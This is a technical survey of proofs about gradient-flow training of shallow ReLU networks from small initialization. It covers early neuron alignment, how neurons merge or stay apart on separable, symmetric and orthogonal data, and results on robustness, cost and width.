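In a cone without an extremal vector, D points well outside the cone, so u·D stays below |D| by at least a fixed amount. As a result, u·D rises at a rate of at least D_min² α²/2. Since u·D always lies between −D_max and D_max, a neuron spends at most time 4D_max/(D_min² α²) in such cones before it goes dead or reaches a cone or face with an extremal vector. This limit does not depend on λ, whereas τ grows as λ shrinks, so for small enough λ one of these happens before τ.

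The last step is to show that a neuron stays at a local maximum on a face once it has reached it, because a small network output does not reverse the push that holds it there. The same holds at local minima for neurons with negative output weights. From then on, D is nearly constant, and s = u·D satisfies ds/dt = c² − s² with c close to |D|. The solution, s = c·tanh(c(t − t₀)), approaches c exponentially fast.

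These last steps weaken the final bound in two ways. The factor in C is huge because the proof allows for each neuron taking the longest possible path between cones. The exponent is smaller than necessary because Boursier and Flammarion use the inequality tanh x ≥ 1 − e^(−x), although for large x the function is much closer to 1, at about 1 − 2e^(−2x). For a neuron that never leaves its cone, the error shrinks with about twice the exponent in the theorem.

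### Saddle points

Boursier and Flammarion prove that G has no saddle points for two-dimensional data. In three dimensions, two data points are enough to create one. Suppose two points with positive labels are 120° apart. In the plane that contains them, the direction at 30° is a minimum of G, as before. But tilting a weight vector out of that plane lowers its product with the first point, so G falls. The direction is therefore a saddle point, with a minimum within the plane and a maximum across it.

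A neuron with a negative output weight that starts near this direction first moves onto the face where the second point is on the boundary, then slides along the face away from the saddle. The closer it lands to the saddle, the longer it takes to leave, with no upper limit. Any theorem that guarantees alignment of all such neurons by a fixed time τ must therefore exclude either saddles or some neurons.

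Boursier and Flammarion also prove a version that allows saddle points but covers only neurons with u·D > 0 at the start, meaning that a and G(w) have the same sign. For a given weight vector w, only one sign of the output weight a qualifies, so if the signs are random, the theorem covers at most half of the neurons.

This version also requires that a neuron never leave a cone or face while it could stay there. The authors doubt that gradient descent always behaves this way, even with very small steps. A neuron that zigzags across a face is never exactly on it, so it can escape if the face later stops attracting it.

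### Two other proofs from 2024

Akshay Kumar and Jarvis Haupt also published proofs of early alignment in 2024, as did Nikita Tsoy and Nikola Konstantinov. According to Boursier and Flammarion, the three results differ mainly in how they handle the kink in the ReLU and in whether they specify how small the starting weights must be.

Tsoy and Konstantinov assume a smooth activation function, which has no kink. They also describe how the first clusters of neurons grow after alignment. Their proof requires the input dimension to be odd, which appears to be a technical artefact. Kumar and Haupt treat more general architectures but assume that gradient flow has a unique solution, which is not always true of ReLU networks. Boursier and Flammarion allow many solutions and rule out only those in which a neuron leaves zero.

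Neither of the other papers gives a bound on the initial scale. The required scale might therefore shrink towards zero as the network gets wider, so their results do not extend to the mean-field limit. The threshold λ* does not depend on the number of neurons, so the theorem still applies in that limit. Boursier and Flammarion use this to show that even an infinitely wide network can fail to fit its training data.

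### How many directions there can be

Every cone or face has at most one extremal vector, because G is linear on it. Each training point has three possible signs, so there are at most 3ⁿ activation patterns, and in a fixed dimension d their number grows at most like n^d. The number of extremal vectors is therefore at most of order min(3ⁿ, n^d). For 1,000 points in ten dimensions, n^d is 10³⁰, which is too large to be a useful limit.

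The actual number of extremal vectors is usually far smaller, because most cones do not contain their own D or its negative. Under the density assumption, there is almost surely at least one. Boursier and Flammarion count one or two in nearly all the data sets for which earlier papers analyzed training to the end.

They include orthogonal inputs in that count, although their later paper gives a number of order 2ⁿ for orthogonal inputs. The number depends on which critical points one counts. With orthogonal inputs and positive labels, G has only one strict local maximum, along the weighted sum of all the points. The weighted sum over any smaller set of points also gives a critical point, but it is not a maximum, because activating the neuron on a missing point raises G.

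The one exception listed is XOR data, where the label depends on whether the first two input coordinates have the same sign. With infinitely many Gaussian inputs, there are exactly four extremal directions: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the first two coordinates, with zeros elsewhere. The proof uses the symmetry of the data. If a weight vector has nonzero entries in the irrelevant coordinates, its product with D has one sign on the first two coordinates and the opposite sign on the rest, so D can't be parallel to the weight vector. A second symmetry argument shows that the first two entries must be equal in absolute value.

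### What happens as the sample grows

In the later paper, Boursier and Flammarion show that the positions of extremal vectors become more predictable with more data, even though the number of cones rises. If the training points are independent draws from a fixed distribution, D(w) is an average over the sample. For large n it approaches its expected value, which is the mean of y·x when points with w·x ≤ 0 contribute zero. The expected value of the largest error over all directions w shrinks like √(d log n / n).

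The law of large numbers has to hold for all w at once, because neurons can point in any direction. D is constant on each full-dimensional cone, and there are at most about n^d cones. The d log n in the rate is the logarithm of this bound.

As the sample size n goes to infinity, the inputs cover all directions, so the cones disappear and G becomes differentiable. In this limit, a direction w is critical if the expected D(w) is zero or parallel to w. Boursier and Flammarion prove that, for any chosen distance, every extremal vector of the sample is within that distance of a solution of the limit problem with probability at least 1 − O(1/n), once n exceeds a constant times d log d. The constant depends on the chosen distance and on the distribution. The result requires the inputs to have a density and the fourth moment of |y·x| to be finite.

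The limit problem is simple to solve for a linear target. Let y = β·x plus mean-zero noise, and let x and −x be equally likely. The product (β·x)x is the same for x and −x, so any half-space bounded by a plane through the origin contributes half of its expectation. The expected D is therefore ½Σβ for every w, where Σ is the second-moment matrix of the inputs. The only directions parallel to it are Σβ and −Σβ. Neurons with positive output weights turn towards Σβ, and those with negative output weights turn towards −Σβ.

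The result concerns where the extremal vectors lie, not how many there are. A finite sample may have several extremal vectors close to each limit direction, so neurons can cluster tightly without all pointing in exactly the same direction. The number of solutions to the limit problem is also unknown in general. For symmetric inputs, Boursier and Flammarion report one direction when a single neuron generates the labels and two when the target is linear. They conjecture that the number stays small whenever a small network generates the labels.

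## Proofs that neurons merge into one or two directions

The theorem of Boursier and Flammarion covers training only up to time τ, when the network's output is still tiny. After that, the errors shrink, D changes with them, and neurons may turn again or drift apart. Several papers from 2021 to 2024 analyze training to the end by assuming data simple enough to keep these later changes under control.

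Most of these proofs use data for which G has a single direction of growth for each sign of the output weight. They first show that every neuron either reaches the direction for its sign or dies, and then that those that reach the same direction stay together while the loss falls.

### Why merged neurons stay merged

The equations of the early phase already contain most of the last step. Take two neurons with positive output weights that are on at the same training points, so they share the same D, and assume |a| = |w| as before. Let u₁ and u₂ be their directions and c = u₁·u₂ the cosine of the angle between them. Each direction obeys du/dt = D − (u·D)u, and therefore

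dc/dt = (1 − c)(u₁·D + u₂·D)

The factor 1 − c is positive unless the neurons already coincide, and u·D is the relative growth rate of a neuron's length. So the two neurons move closer together as long as the sum of their growth rates is positive, and they move apart if both shrink. This holds at any time in training, with D computed from the current errors. A proof then has to show that the neurons in a group keep the same activation pattern and don't shrink.

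A group like this is also linear on the points where it is active. It outputs v·x there, with v = Σ a_j w_j, so known results about linear networks apply to it.

### Two well-separated classes

Phuong and Lampert (2021), in *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data*, carried out this plan for a network of any width. Their data is orthogonally separable, meaning that two points have a positive dot product if they share a label and a dot product of zero or less if they don't.

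For these data, G has exactly one strict maximum and one strict minimum. If a weight vector is off at some positive point, tilting it towards that point raises its inner product with every positive point and with no negative point, so G can still increase. Similarly, if a weight vector is on at a negative point, tilting it away from that point can increase G. A maximum must therefore be on at every positive point and at no negative point.

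This step fails for other data. In the earlier example with two positive points 120° apart, turning a neuron towards one point lowers its inner product with the other.

The rest of the proof uses the fact that, with the logistic loss, the error at a point always has the same sign as its label, however well the network fits. For the positive group, D therefore remains a sum of positive points with positive weights. Its inner product with every neuron in the group is positive, so the neurons keep growing, never separate and never change their activation pattern. From then on, the network consists of two independent linear networks, one for each label.

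The groups can still turn after the neurons merge. Early in training, the positive group points along the unweighted sum of the positive points. Later, the points with the smallest outputs have the largest errors and dominate D. This turns the group towards the max-margin direction, the u that makes the smallest product u·x over the positive points as large as possible. For example, suppose ten positive points lie near 0° and one lies at 60°, all of length 1, and the negative points lie between 150° and 270°. The positive neurons first merge at about 5° and then turn together to about 30°.

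In the limit, every neuron that is still active points in the max-margin direction of either the positive points or the negative points. The theorem also assumes that the points with the smallest margins span the whole input space, but Phuong and Lampert think this assumption is unnecessary. They tested the prediction by training 100 neurons on 500 points in 20 dimensions with ordinary SGD. After training, the weight matrix had rank two, and most neurons had a cosine above 0.9 with the predicted direction. A four-layer network gave similar results, but Chou and colleagues still describe the theory for more than two layers as widely open.

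### How small the starting weights must be

Phuong and Lampert rely on Maennel and colleagues' analysis of the early phase, so their theorem applies to starting weights that are "small enough", without an explicit bound. Min, Mallada and Vidal provided bounds in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*. They require inputs with opposite labels to have strictly negative inner products. They measure the separation by μ, the smallest cosine between any two of the vectors y_k x_k, which is positive for orthogonally separable data without right angles.

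Their bound on the alignment time relies on the one-way switching mentioned earlier: a neuron with a positive output weight only gains positive points and loses negative ones. Suppose all points have length 1 and the neuron is on at n_a of them. Then

|D|² = Σ_i Σ_k (y_i x_i)·(y_k x_k) ≥ μ n_a²

where both sums run over the active points. D thus has length at least n_a√μ, and the neuron turns fast enough to change its pattern within a time of order 1/(n_a√μ). In the slowest case it starts on at all the negative points and at no positive one. As it loses the negative points and gains the positive ones, the terms 1/n_a add up to at most about 2(1 + ln n). Every neuron therefore reaches its final cone or dies by a time t₁ of order (log n)/√μ. This uses a loss summed over the points. With an averaged loss, the time is n times longer.

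Replacing the network's output with zero is accurate only up to a time of order (1/n) log(1/(ε√h)), where h is the number of neurons and ε is the starting scale. For alignment to finish by then, ε must be of order

n^(−n/√μ)/√h

or smaller. For 100 points with μ = 0.25, and ignoring the hidden constants, n^(−n/√μ) is 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is too small for standard double-precision arithmetic to represent. Min, Mallada and Vidal themselves saw alignment with starting weights of about 10⁻⁶, so the requirement reflects how the proof works more than how networks behave.

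Once the neurons reach their cones, the loss falls at least as fast as a constant divided by time, provided each label has at least one live neuron. In the limit, the stable rank of the weight matrix, a measure of how many directions carry most of its size, is at most 2. This is a looser result than Phuong and Lampert's. The theorem does not prove the exact alignment within each cone, which is supported by an informal argument and an experiment.

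Few raw data sets meet the condition. Pixel values are never negative, for example, so the inner product of two images is never negative, even when their labels differ. Subtracting the average image makes the condition hold approximately for pictures of the handwritten digits 0 and 1.

*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) extended the result to more than two classes, with one network output per class. In the limit of long training, the hidden layer's outputs for all points of a class lie along one direction, and the directions for different classes are orthogonal. Since hidden outputs cannot be negative, this orthogonality means that each class has its own group of neurons and no neuron responds to two classes. Each group responds to a point of its class in proportion to the point's inner product with that class's max-margin direction.

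This is a version of neural collapse, a pattern that researchers have observed in the last layer of trained deep networks. Min and colleagues chose orthogonally separable data partly because precise descriptions of the final weights exist only for data with a simple structure.

### Symmetric data

*Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that a plane through the origin separates the two labels and that, for every training point x, the set also contains −x with the opposite label. Points with the same label may now be at obtuse angles to each other. The network uses leaky ReLU, φ(z) = max(z, αz) with α between 0 and 1, so no neuron can die.

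In G, the point x with label 1 and its mirror image −x with label −1 together contribute

φ(w·x) − φ(−w·x) = (1 + α) w·x

The kinks in G cancel, so G is linear and D is the same vector for every neuron. The activation cones therefore have no effect in the early phase. Each neuron ends up along D with a positive output weight or along −D with a negative one, depending on the initial sign of a + b, where b is the component of w along D. With m neurons, both groups are non-empty with probability 1 − 2^(−(m−1)).

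To track the groups as training continues, Lyu and colleagues compare the network with one that has only two neurons. If all the neurons in a group are exact multiples of one neuron, with their output weights scaled the same way, gradient flow preserves the proportions. A network of a thousand neurons in two such groups then follows the same path as a two-neuron network. The neurons in the original network are only approximately proportional, but the approximation improves as the starting weights shrink.

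The two-neuron network provably ends with one neuron along w* and an equally large one along −w*, where w* is the max-margin direction for the whole data set. The two neurons' outputs add up to a multiple of w*·x, so the classifier is exactly linear.

The comparison holds for a fixed training time as the starting weights go to zero, but the theorem is about starting weights of a fixed small size and unlimited training time. One can't simply exchange the two limits, so Lyu and colleagues prove separately that gradient flow stays near the best direction once it has come close enough with large enough weights.

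Without symmetry, the linear classifier may not have the largest margin. Lyu and colleagues take any linearly separable data set and add three positive points. One lies far out along w*, and the other two lie far apart on opposite sides, barely on the positive side of the boundary. A network with a bent boundary could classify these two points with a larger margin. Gradient flow from small weights still ends at the function of a single leaky ReLU neuron along w*, which has a straight boundary, so the neurons can merge even when the resulting margin is suboptimal.

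*When Both Layers Learn* (2026) also finds two opposite groups with linear regression targets, using gradient descent with finite steps and noisy data. It proves that one neuron turns towards the target vector β and another towards −β in a number of steps of order 1/(step size × |β|). The starting scale only has to be below a constant times √|β|. The constant does not depend on the dimension, but it is extremely small, about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁸ for alignment within 45°.

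*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* reports 60 runs of SGD on networks with 4, 16 or 64 neurons. Each neuron's share of the final fit closely tracked the share predicted from the starting weights.

### Two nearby points with opposite labels

*Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks* (Wang and Ma, 2023) studies a case in which merged groups of neurons change their activation patterns after the early phase. The data consist of several copies each of one positive point x₊ and one negative point x₋, with p times as many copies of x₊ as of x₋. Both points have length 1, and the angle Δ between them is small. The output weights, half positive and half negative, stay fixed during training.

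In one of their runs, Δ is 12° and p is 4. Put x₊ at 0° and x₋ at 12°. The proof divides training into four phases:

| Phase | Neurons with positive output weights | Neurons with negative output weights | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | gather near −4°, on at both points | gather near 90°, on only at x₋ | reaches 80% |
| II | turn towards −78°, still on at both points | stay near 90° | 80%, later 100% |
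| III | stay at −78°, on only at x₊ | stay at 90° | 100% |
| IV | stay at −78° | switch on at x₊ and turn slightly | 100% |

In Phase I, early alignment, between 21% and 29% of all neurons join the positive group, between 7.5% and 20.5% join the negative group, and the rest die. This phase is very short because a fixed output weight that is large compared with w moves w along D almost at once. The alignment time in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* is also proportional to the starting length of the weight vectors.

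The network then classifies everything as positive, which is right for four points in five. This plateau lasts for a time proportional to p/Δ², so halving the angle makes it four times as long. Starting from smaller weight vectors doesn't shorten it.

The rule for staying on a face explains the later phases. Let e₊ and e₋ be the total errors at the two points, summed over all copies of each point. The negative group lies on the face perpendicular to x₊. For it to stay there, x₊ must count with weight η = e₋ cos Δ/e₊, which can be at most 1. At the start e₊ is p times e₋, so η is small. As the larger positive group fits x₊, e₊ falls. Once e₊ drops below e₋ cos Δ, η would have to exceed 1, so the negative group leaves the face and all its neurons become active on x₊ together.

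The positive group can stay on the face perpendicular to x₋ only if e₊ cos Δ ≤ e₋. In phase III both conditions hold, so the errors are nearly equal. When the angle Δ is small, only a narrow range of errors meets both conditions, so the phase lasts only a fraction of order Δ² of the time before it.

The final network again has two directions. The negative group's direction depends on the ratio of the two groups' sizes, which the random starting weights determine. In the 12° example, it can lie anywhere from about 75° to 90°. Wang and Ma also prove that the final network isn't a local maximum of the margin.

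The one-way rule for switching on and off does not apply here because the two points have opposite labels and an acute angle between them. Wang and Ma instead follow each switch explicitly, which is feasible with only two distinct points. They also assume p cos Δ > 1. Otherwise the vector p x₊ − x₋ would lie outside the cone where a neuron is on at both points, and the positive group would go straight to the face perpendicular to x₋, skipping the long plateau.

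### Learning a single neuron

With the square loss, an error changes sign when the network's output passes the label. D may then no longer point in a direction in which the merged neurons grow, so they could separate. Chistikov and colleagues rule this out when a single neuron v* produces the labels and every input lies within 45° of v*, which means any two inputs are less than 90° apart.

The neurons that survive the early phase align with the label-weighted sum of the inputs, which usually doesn't point along v*. For example, if two inputs of length 1 lie at 20° and −20° and v* lies at 15°, the neurons first merge at about 2° and then have to turn together to 15° as they grow.

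While all these neurons are on at every training point, the network computes v·x there, and

D = (1/n) Σ_k ((v* − v)·x_k) x_k

The neurons stay together as long as v·D is positive, which holds exactly when v is inside an ellipsoid whose surface passes through the origin and v*. Training could push v out through some parts of this surface, so Chistikov and colleagues cut those parts away. They prove that v never leaves the remaining region and that a neuron with any weight vector in this region is active at all the training points. During training, the components of v pass their targets one by one, starting with the component along the direction in which the inputs are largest.

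The loss converges to zero exponentially fast, at a rate that doesn't depend on the starting scale λ. For a fixed λ, the neurons generally keep small angles between them. As λ goes to zero, these angles vanish, and every neuron that remains points along v*. The required λ is again exponentially small in the number of points. In simulations with 200 neurons in up to 1,024 dimensions, the largest final angle shrank steadily as λ decreased from ordinary values.

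If inputs may lie more than 45° from v*, the proof no longer guarantees that the merged neurons stay active on every input, and they might split up. Chistikov and colleagues name this as the main obstacle to connecting their result with the one for orthogonal inputs. They also found data sets that satisfy their condition where training ends with one direction, even though a network with two directions fits the labels with smaller weights.

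### When neurons learn averages of several features

Merging can make a network fragile. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) study data in k clusters whose centres are orthogonal vectors of length √d in d dimensions. Each point is a centre plus random noise, and each cluster has one of two labels. They fix the output weights and train the weight vectors and biases by gradient descent, starting from small values.

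Gradient descent turns every neuron with a positive output weight towards the average of all the positive cluster centres, and every neuron with a negative output weight towards the average of the negative ones, even though using one neuron per cluster would be a natural solution. The noise within clusters helps to explain this. At the start, a random neuron is active at some points in nearly every cluster, so nearly every cluster with the matching label pulls on it. If a cluster were a single point, a neuron inactive at that point would get no pull from it.

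The trained network classifies new points from the same clusters almost perfectly, but a small change to the input can change the predicted label. For a point at a positive centre, subtracting 1/k times each positive centre and adding 1/k times each negative one makes the positive and negative parts of the output equal, so any further step in the same direction changes the label. The k centres are orthogonal with length √d, so this change has length √(d/k), which is about 17.5 for d = 3,072 and k = 10, the values in one of the paper's simulations. The random noise in each point has length about 55 but almost no effect on the classification, because very little of it lies along the centres.

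Li and colleagues also show that a network with one neuron per cluster would withstand changes of order √d, about √k times larger. Gradient descent finds such a network if each label specifies the cluster instead of just one of two classes. Each neuron then aligns with a single cluster centre, and subtracting the total predicted probability of the negative clusters from that of the positive ones gives a robust two-class classifier.

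The robustness comes from both the finer labels and the way gradient descent uses them. The labels alone don't guarantee it, since Li and colleagues construct a network that predicts the clusters almost perfectly but is as fragile as the averaging network. Each neuron in their network still mixes in the other centres with the same label.

The theorem assumes that d is at least of order k¹⁰, which is about ten billion dimensions for ten clusters, ignoring constants. The simulations show the same averaging in 3,072 dimensions. Li and colleagues also trained deeper networks on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, with either ten labels or the same ten classes grouped into two. On both datasets, the networks trained with ten labels were more robust to deliberate changes to the images on the two-class task.

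## Orthogonal data: neurons that keep separate sets of points

In most of the preceding proofs, neurons merge because when a neuron turns towards one data point, its inner products with the others also change. If all inputs are orthogonal, turning towards one point leaves the other inner products unchanged, and neurons can keep different directions to the end of training. Orthogonal data need at least as many dimensions as points. For inputs on a line with a bias, at most two points can be orthogonal.

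### Products that change independently

Let the inputs be orthonormal, meaning mutually orthogonal and of length 1. Taking the product of dw/dt = aD with x_k then leaves a single term:

d(w·x_k)/dt = (a/n)(y_k − f(x_k)) if the neuron is on at x_k, and 0 if it is off.

A neuron that is off at a point therefore stays off there for the rest of training, whatever happens at the other points. Early on, f is close to zero, so if a neuron has a positive output weight, training increases its inner products with the positive points at which it is on. Its inner products with the negative points at which it is on fall to zero and stay there. The neuron then remains on only at its starting set, the points at which it was on at the start and whose labels have the same sign as its output weight. Its direction settles along the sum of these points, weighted by the absolute values of their labels.

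Neurons that start out active on different sets of points settle in different directions. If all labels are 1 and two neurons each start out active on a random half of the points, about a quarter of all the points are in both sets, and the neurons end up about 60° apart.

Boursier and Flammarion's general-position assumption excludes inputs that are exactly orthogonal, because a neuron's D can then lie on the edge of its cone. Orthogonal data therefore need a separate proof.

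For orthogonal data, setting the ReLU's slope at zero to 0 is the only fixed choice that guarantees the equation has a solution for all time. The same choice left the equation without a solution in the earlier example, where points with opposite labels were 60° apart.

### One neuron for each sign

That fact about the slope comes from Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), whose paper *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* gave the first full analysis of training on orthogonal data. They assume that |a| = |w| at the start, that at least one neuron with a positive output weight starts out active on all the positive points, and that at least one with a negative output weight starts out active on all the negative points. Under these assumptions, gradient flow reaches zero loss if the starting scale λ is small enough.

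Let D₊ be 1/n times the label-weighted sum of all positive points, and D₋ the same for the negative points. Suppose D₊ is the longer of the two. The neurons that are on at every positive point align with D₊. As they grow, their combined output at each positive point is proportional to its label, so all the errors there shrink by the same factor and D keeps its direction. The sum u of these neurons' squared lengths approximately follows

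du/dt = 2|D₊|(1 − u/(n|D₊|))u

This is a logistic curve, which rises exponentially and levels off at n|D₊|, where the network fits every positive label. Neurons with smaller starting sets have a shorter D and grow more slowly. By the time they are large enough to affect the network's output, almost no error is left at their points.

The positive group finishes growing at about t = ln(1/λ)/|D₊|. The network then stays near a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall. The negative group grows in the same way at about t = ln(1/λ)/|D₋|. Boursier and colleagues trained a network of 60 neurons on two orthogonal points, with |D₊| twice |D₋|. The loss first dropped after about 5,000 steps and again after about 11,000.

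The final network is equivalent to two neurons, one along D₊ and one along −D₋. As λ goes to zero, it approaches the network with the smallest sum of squared weights among all those that fit the data. A neuron with |a| = |w| that fits a set of points alone adds the square root of the sum of their squared labels to half this sum. One neuron for 64 points with label 1 therefore adds 8, whereas two neurons with 32 points each add 11.3 in total and 64 separate neurons add 64. The function with the smallest sum of squared weights may not be the simplest one that fits the data. In the run with two points, a straight line would have fitted the data, but the network learned a function with two kinks and a smaller sum.

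The assumption about the starting neurons requires a very wide network. The probability that a random neuron has a positive output weight and is on at all of 32 positive points is 2⁻³³, so a network needs about 8.6 billion neurons to have one such neuron on average. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, proved that a width of this order is needed to reach the global minimum. Neurons can't switch on at new points, so the right patterns must be present at the start. With weight decay and m randomly directed neurons, training misses the minimum with probability at least 1 − m·2^(−n*), where n* is the number of points with the more common sign. For 1,000 neurons and 32 points of each sign, the chance of reaching it is below one in four million at any starting scale.

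### How few neurons can fit the data

Merely fitting the labels takes far fewer neurons. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, show that every point needs at least one neuron that is active on it at initialization and has an output weight of the right sign. A random neuron meets both requirements for a given point with probability ¼, so m neurons are enough for all n points with probability at least 1 − n(3/4)^m. For 64 points, 31 neurons raise this probability to at least 99%.

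They also prove that each point keeps such a neuron throughout training. If the last neuron with a positive output weight is about to switch off at a positive point, the network's output there is zero or negative, so the error is at least as large as the label and pushes the neuron's product with the point back up. The argument works at any starting scale if |a| ≥ |w|. Many networks fit the data, however, and the argument does not determine which one training reaches.

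### Which neuron grows next

Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, answer that question for small starting weights. Every neuron starts in a random direction with |a| = |w| = α, and their theorem describes the limit as α goes to zero. It requires that

- every data point belongs to at least one neuron's starting set;
- no starting set is empty, and no two neurons have the same one;
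- two neurons never tie for the next place in the procedure below.

Ties occur only for exceptional labels. The conditions on the sets hold with probability at least

1 − n(3/4)^m − ½m(m + 3)·2^(−n̄−1)

where n̄ is the number of points with the less common sign. The middle term requires a width of at least about log(n)/log(4/3), and the last one limits how wide the network may be. Town and colleagues summarise the upper limit as a width far below 2^(n/2). When the labels are evenly split between the signs, however, their formula needs a width far below 2^(n/4). For 64 points, 32 of each sign, it guarantees the conditions with a probability above 99% from 31 neurons to well over 1,000, and it guarantees nothing beyond about 130,000.

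Under these conditions, a short procedure predicts the course of training without training the network. Write the length of each neuron as α^p, so that p starts at 1 and the neuron reaches ordinary size when p = 0. Measure time in units of ln(1/α). An aligned neuron grows exponentially at the rate |D|, so its p falls at the rate |D|. The procedure is:

1. For each neuron that is still small, compute D from the points in its starting set that the network doesn't yet fit.
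2. Divide its p by |D|. The neuron with the smallest quotient grows next, after that much time.
3. That neuron fits all the remaining points in its set at once. Update p for the other neurons, remove the fitted points from their sets, and start again.

Our example has three orthonormal points x₁, x₂ and x₃ with labels 3, 4 and 2, and three neurons with positive output weights. As before, we leave out the factor 1/n.

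| Neuron | Starting set | Length of D at first | p at time 0.2 | Length of D afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁, x₂ | 5 | 0 | has grown |
| B | x₂, x₃ | 4.47 | 0.11 | 2 |
| C | x₃ | 2 | 0.6 | 2 |

Neuron A grows at time 0.2 and fits x₁ and x₂, which leaves only x₃ for B and C. They now grow at the same rate, but B is far ahead because of x₂, a point that A ended up fitting. B fits x₃ at about time 0.25, and C stays negligible for good. The final network has cost 5 + 2 = 7, while the minimum is √29, or about 5.4.

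Town and colleagues proved that as α goes to zero, the weights converge to this sequence of plateaus and jumps, uniformly over any closed interval of time that contains no jump. Each plateau is a saddle point of the loss, and each jump adds one neuron. The theorem does not specify how small α must be for a given data set. In the example, α = 10⁻⁶ would be too large, because B would already have length 0.23 when A finishes, leaving hardly any plateau between the two jumps.

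The proof proceeds from one jump to the next. After the first alignment, neurons with positive output weights are off at all negative points, and neurons with negative output weights are off at all positive points, so the network splits into two that train independently. For each of these, the proof must track how far every small neuron has grown and show that a growing neuron doesn't spoil the existing fit. For example, B is still on at x₂ when it grows, but its inner product with x₂ stopped rising when A fitted that point. Its inner product with x₃ keeps growing, so B turns towards x₃ and its effect at x₂ becomes negligible.

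If some neuron's starting set contains every positive point, that neuron has the longest D among those with positive output weights and fits all the positive labels in one jump. If another neuron does the same for the negative points, the procedure ends after two jumps, as in the 2022 theorem.

### Six neurons and 64 points

Town and colleagues tested the procedure on six neurons and 64 orthonormal points in 64 dimensions. They used the absolute values of random Gaussian numbers as labels, so that all the labels were positive and only one of the two independent processes would appear in the plots. The starting length was e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so they stored the logarithm of the scale separately. They ran gradient descent with step size 0.01 until the loss fell below 10⁻²⁰.

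The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped at the times the procedure predicted. The first drop came after about 507,000 steps, just after one neuron had become much larger than the others. The neurons that had not yet fitted any points then turned quickly to their new predicted directions. On a logarithmic scale, each neuron's length rose along straight segments that became less steep whenever another neuron fitted some of its points.

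Six neurons are about the fewest that could be expected to work here. If all their output weights are positive, each of the 64 points has a 1 in 64 chance of being outside every starting set, so six random neurons cover all the points only about 37% of the time.

### How width decides the outcome

Two neurons with the same starting set have the same D throughout training, so they merge and act as one. Town and colleagues exclude such pairs for simplicity, but expect the theorem to hold with them included if each group of merged neurons counts as one neuron.

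Neurons with different starting sets stay apart in direction, but they do not necessarily all contribute. At moderate widths, each neuron that grows fits roughly half of the remaining points of its sign. For 64 positive points, successive neurons fit about 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The effective width is therefore close to log₂ n for each sign, even in a network of a thousand neurons, most of which stay negligible like neuron C.

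This halving also keeps the cost low. If all 64 labels are 1, the seven neurons cost 17.9 in total, compared with a minimum of 8. For larger n the ratio approaches 2.4. Allowing for uneven halving and for the last few points, Town and colleagues prove that the cost is at most

5(√n₊ + √n₋)·max|y_k|

with high probability, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative points. The minimum cost also grows like √n for labels of comparable size, so training ends within a constant factor of it. The probability in this theorem is informative only for enormous data sets, however. With the constants in the proof, n would have to exceed 10⁴⁰.

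At realistic sizes, the evidence comes from simulations. In runs with small starting weights and a width that grew like log n, both the final and minimum costs grew like √n.

The bound doesn't show what happens as the network gets wider, because its proof allows the neurons to grow in any order. In fact, neurons with a long D tend to grow first, and a wider network contains neurons with a longer D. Among 1,000 random neurons with positive output weights, the best is on at about 45 of 64 positive points, so the first jump would fit well over half of them. In simulations with 32 points, the cost approached the minimum as the width increased. With PyTorch's default starting weights, which are much larger, the cost kept rising with width instead. How the cost depends on width for starting weights between these sizes is an open problem.

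### Inputs that are nearly orthogonal

The 2022 proof extends to inputs whose dot products are at most of order λ, the initialization scale. With larger correlations, neurons can turn while they grow, and Boursier and colleagues consider the problem as hard as the general case. In 2022 they also trained 200 neurons on 75 random points in 150 dimensions. The loss again plateaued once before approaching zero, and two directions accounted for about 80% of the final weights' variance. They contrast this with the two-neuron solution for orthogonal inputs, but 200 neurons are far too few to reach that solution even when the inputs are exactly orthogonal. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the remaining 20% comes from correlations.

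Convergence to zero loss is more robust. The theorem of Dana and colleagues covers weakly correlated inputs, a condition that random data meet with high probability if the dimension is at least of order n². Their simulations suggest that this requirement is much too strict, since networks in 100 dimensions usually fitted up to about 2,900 points. For high-dimensional random data, *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that a shallow ReLU model's activation patterns settle quickly and that the model ends close to the minimum-norm solution, with a gap of order √(n/s), where s is the sum of the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix. For standard Gaussian inputs, s is the dimension.

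Town and colleagues suggest that the analysis of the full sequence of plateaus and jumps could be extended to weakly correlated inputs or to clusters with orthogonal centres. Clusters may behave differently, since Li and colleagues found that noise within them makes neurons average over all clusters with the same label.

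## Targets with several features: how neurons divide among them

Orthogonal inputs let neurons keep separate directions. Most targets with several features don't guarantee this separation, and the network fits them only if each feature has some neurons aligned with it. Such alignment has been proved mainly for two kinds of target. In XOR data, the neurons divide into four groups during the early phase. When a small network generates the labels, the neurons can merge first and divide later.

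### Four directions from random starting weights

In the XOR data mentioned earlier, let the label be positive when the first two coordinates have different signs. Let μ₁ = (1, −1) and μ₂ = (1, 1) in those coordinates, with zeros elsewhere. Positive points lie toward μ₁ or −μ₁, and negative points lie toward μ₂ or −μ₂. A linear classifier can do no better than guessing, because x and −x have the same label. Four ReLU neurons are enough to classify the data, because their weighted outputs can sum to |μ₁·x| − |μ₂·x|.

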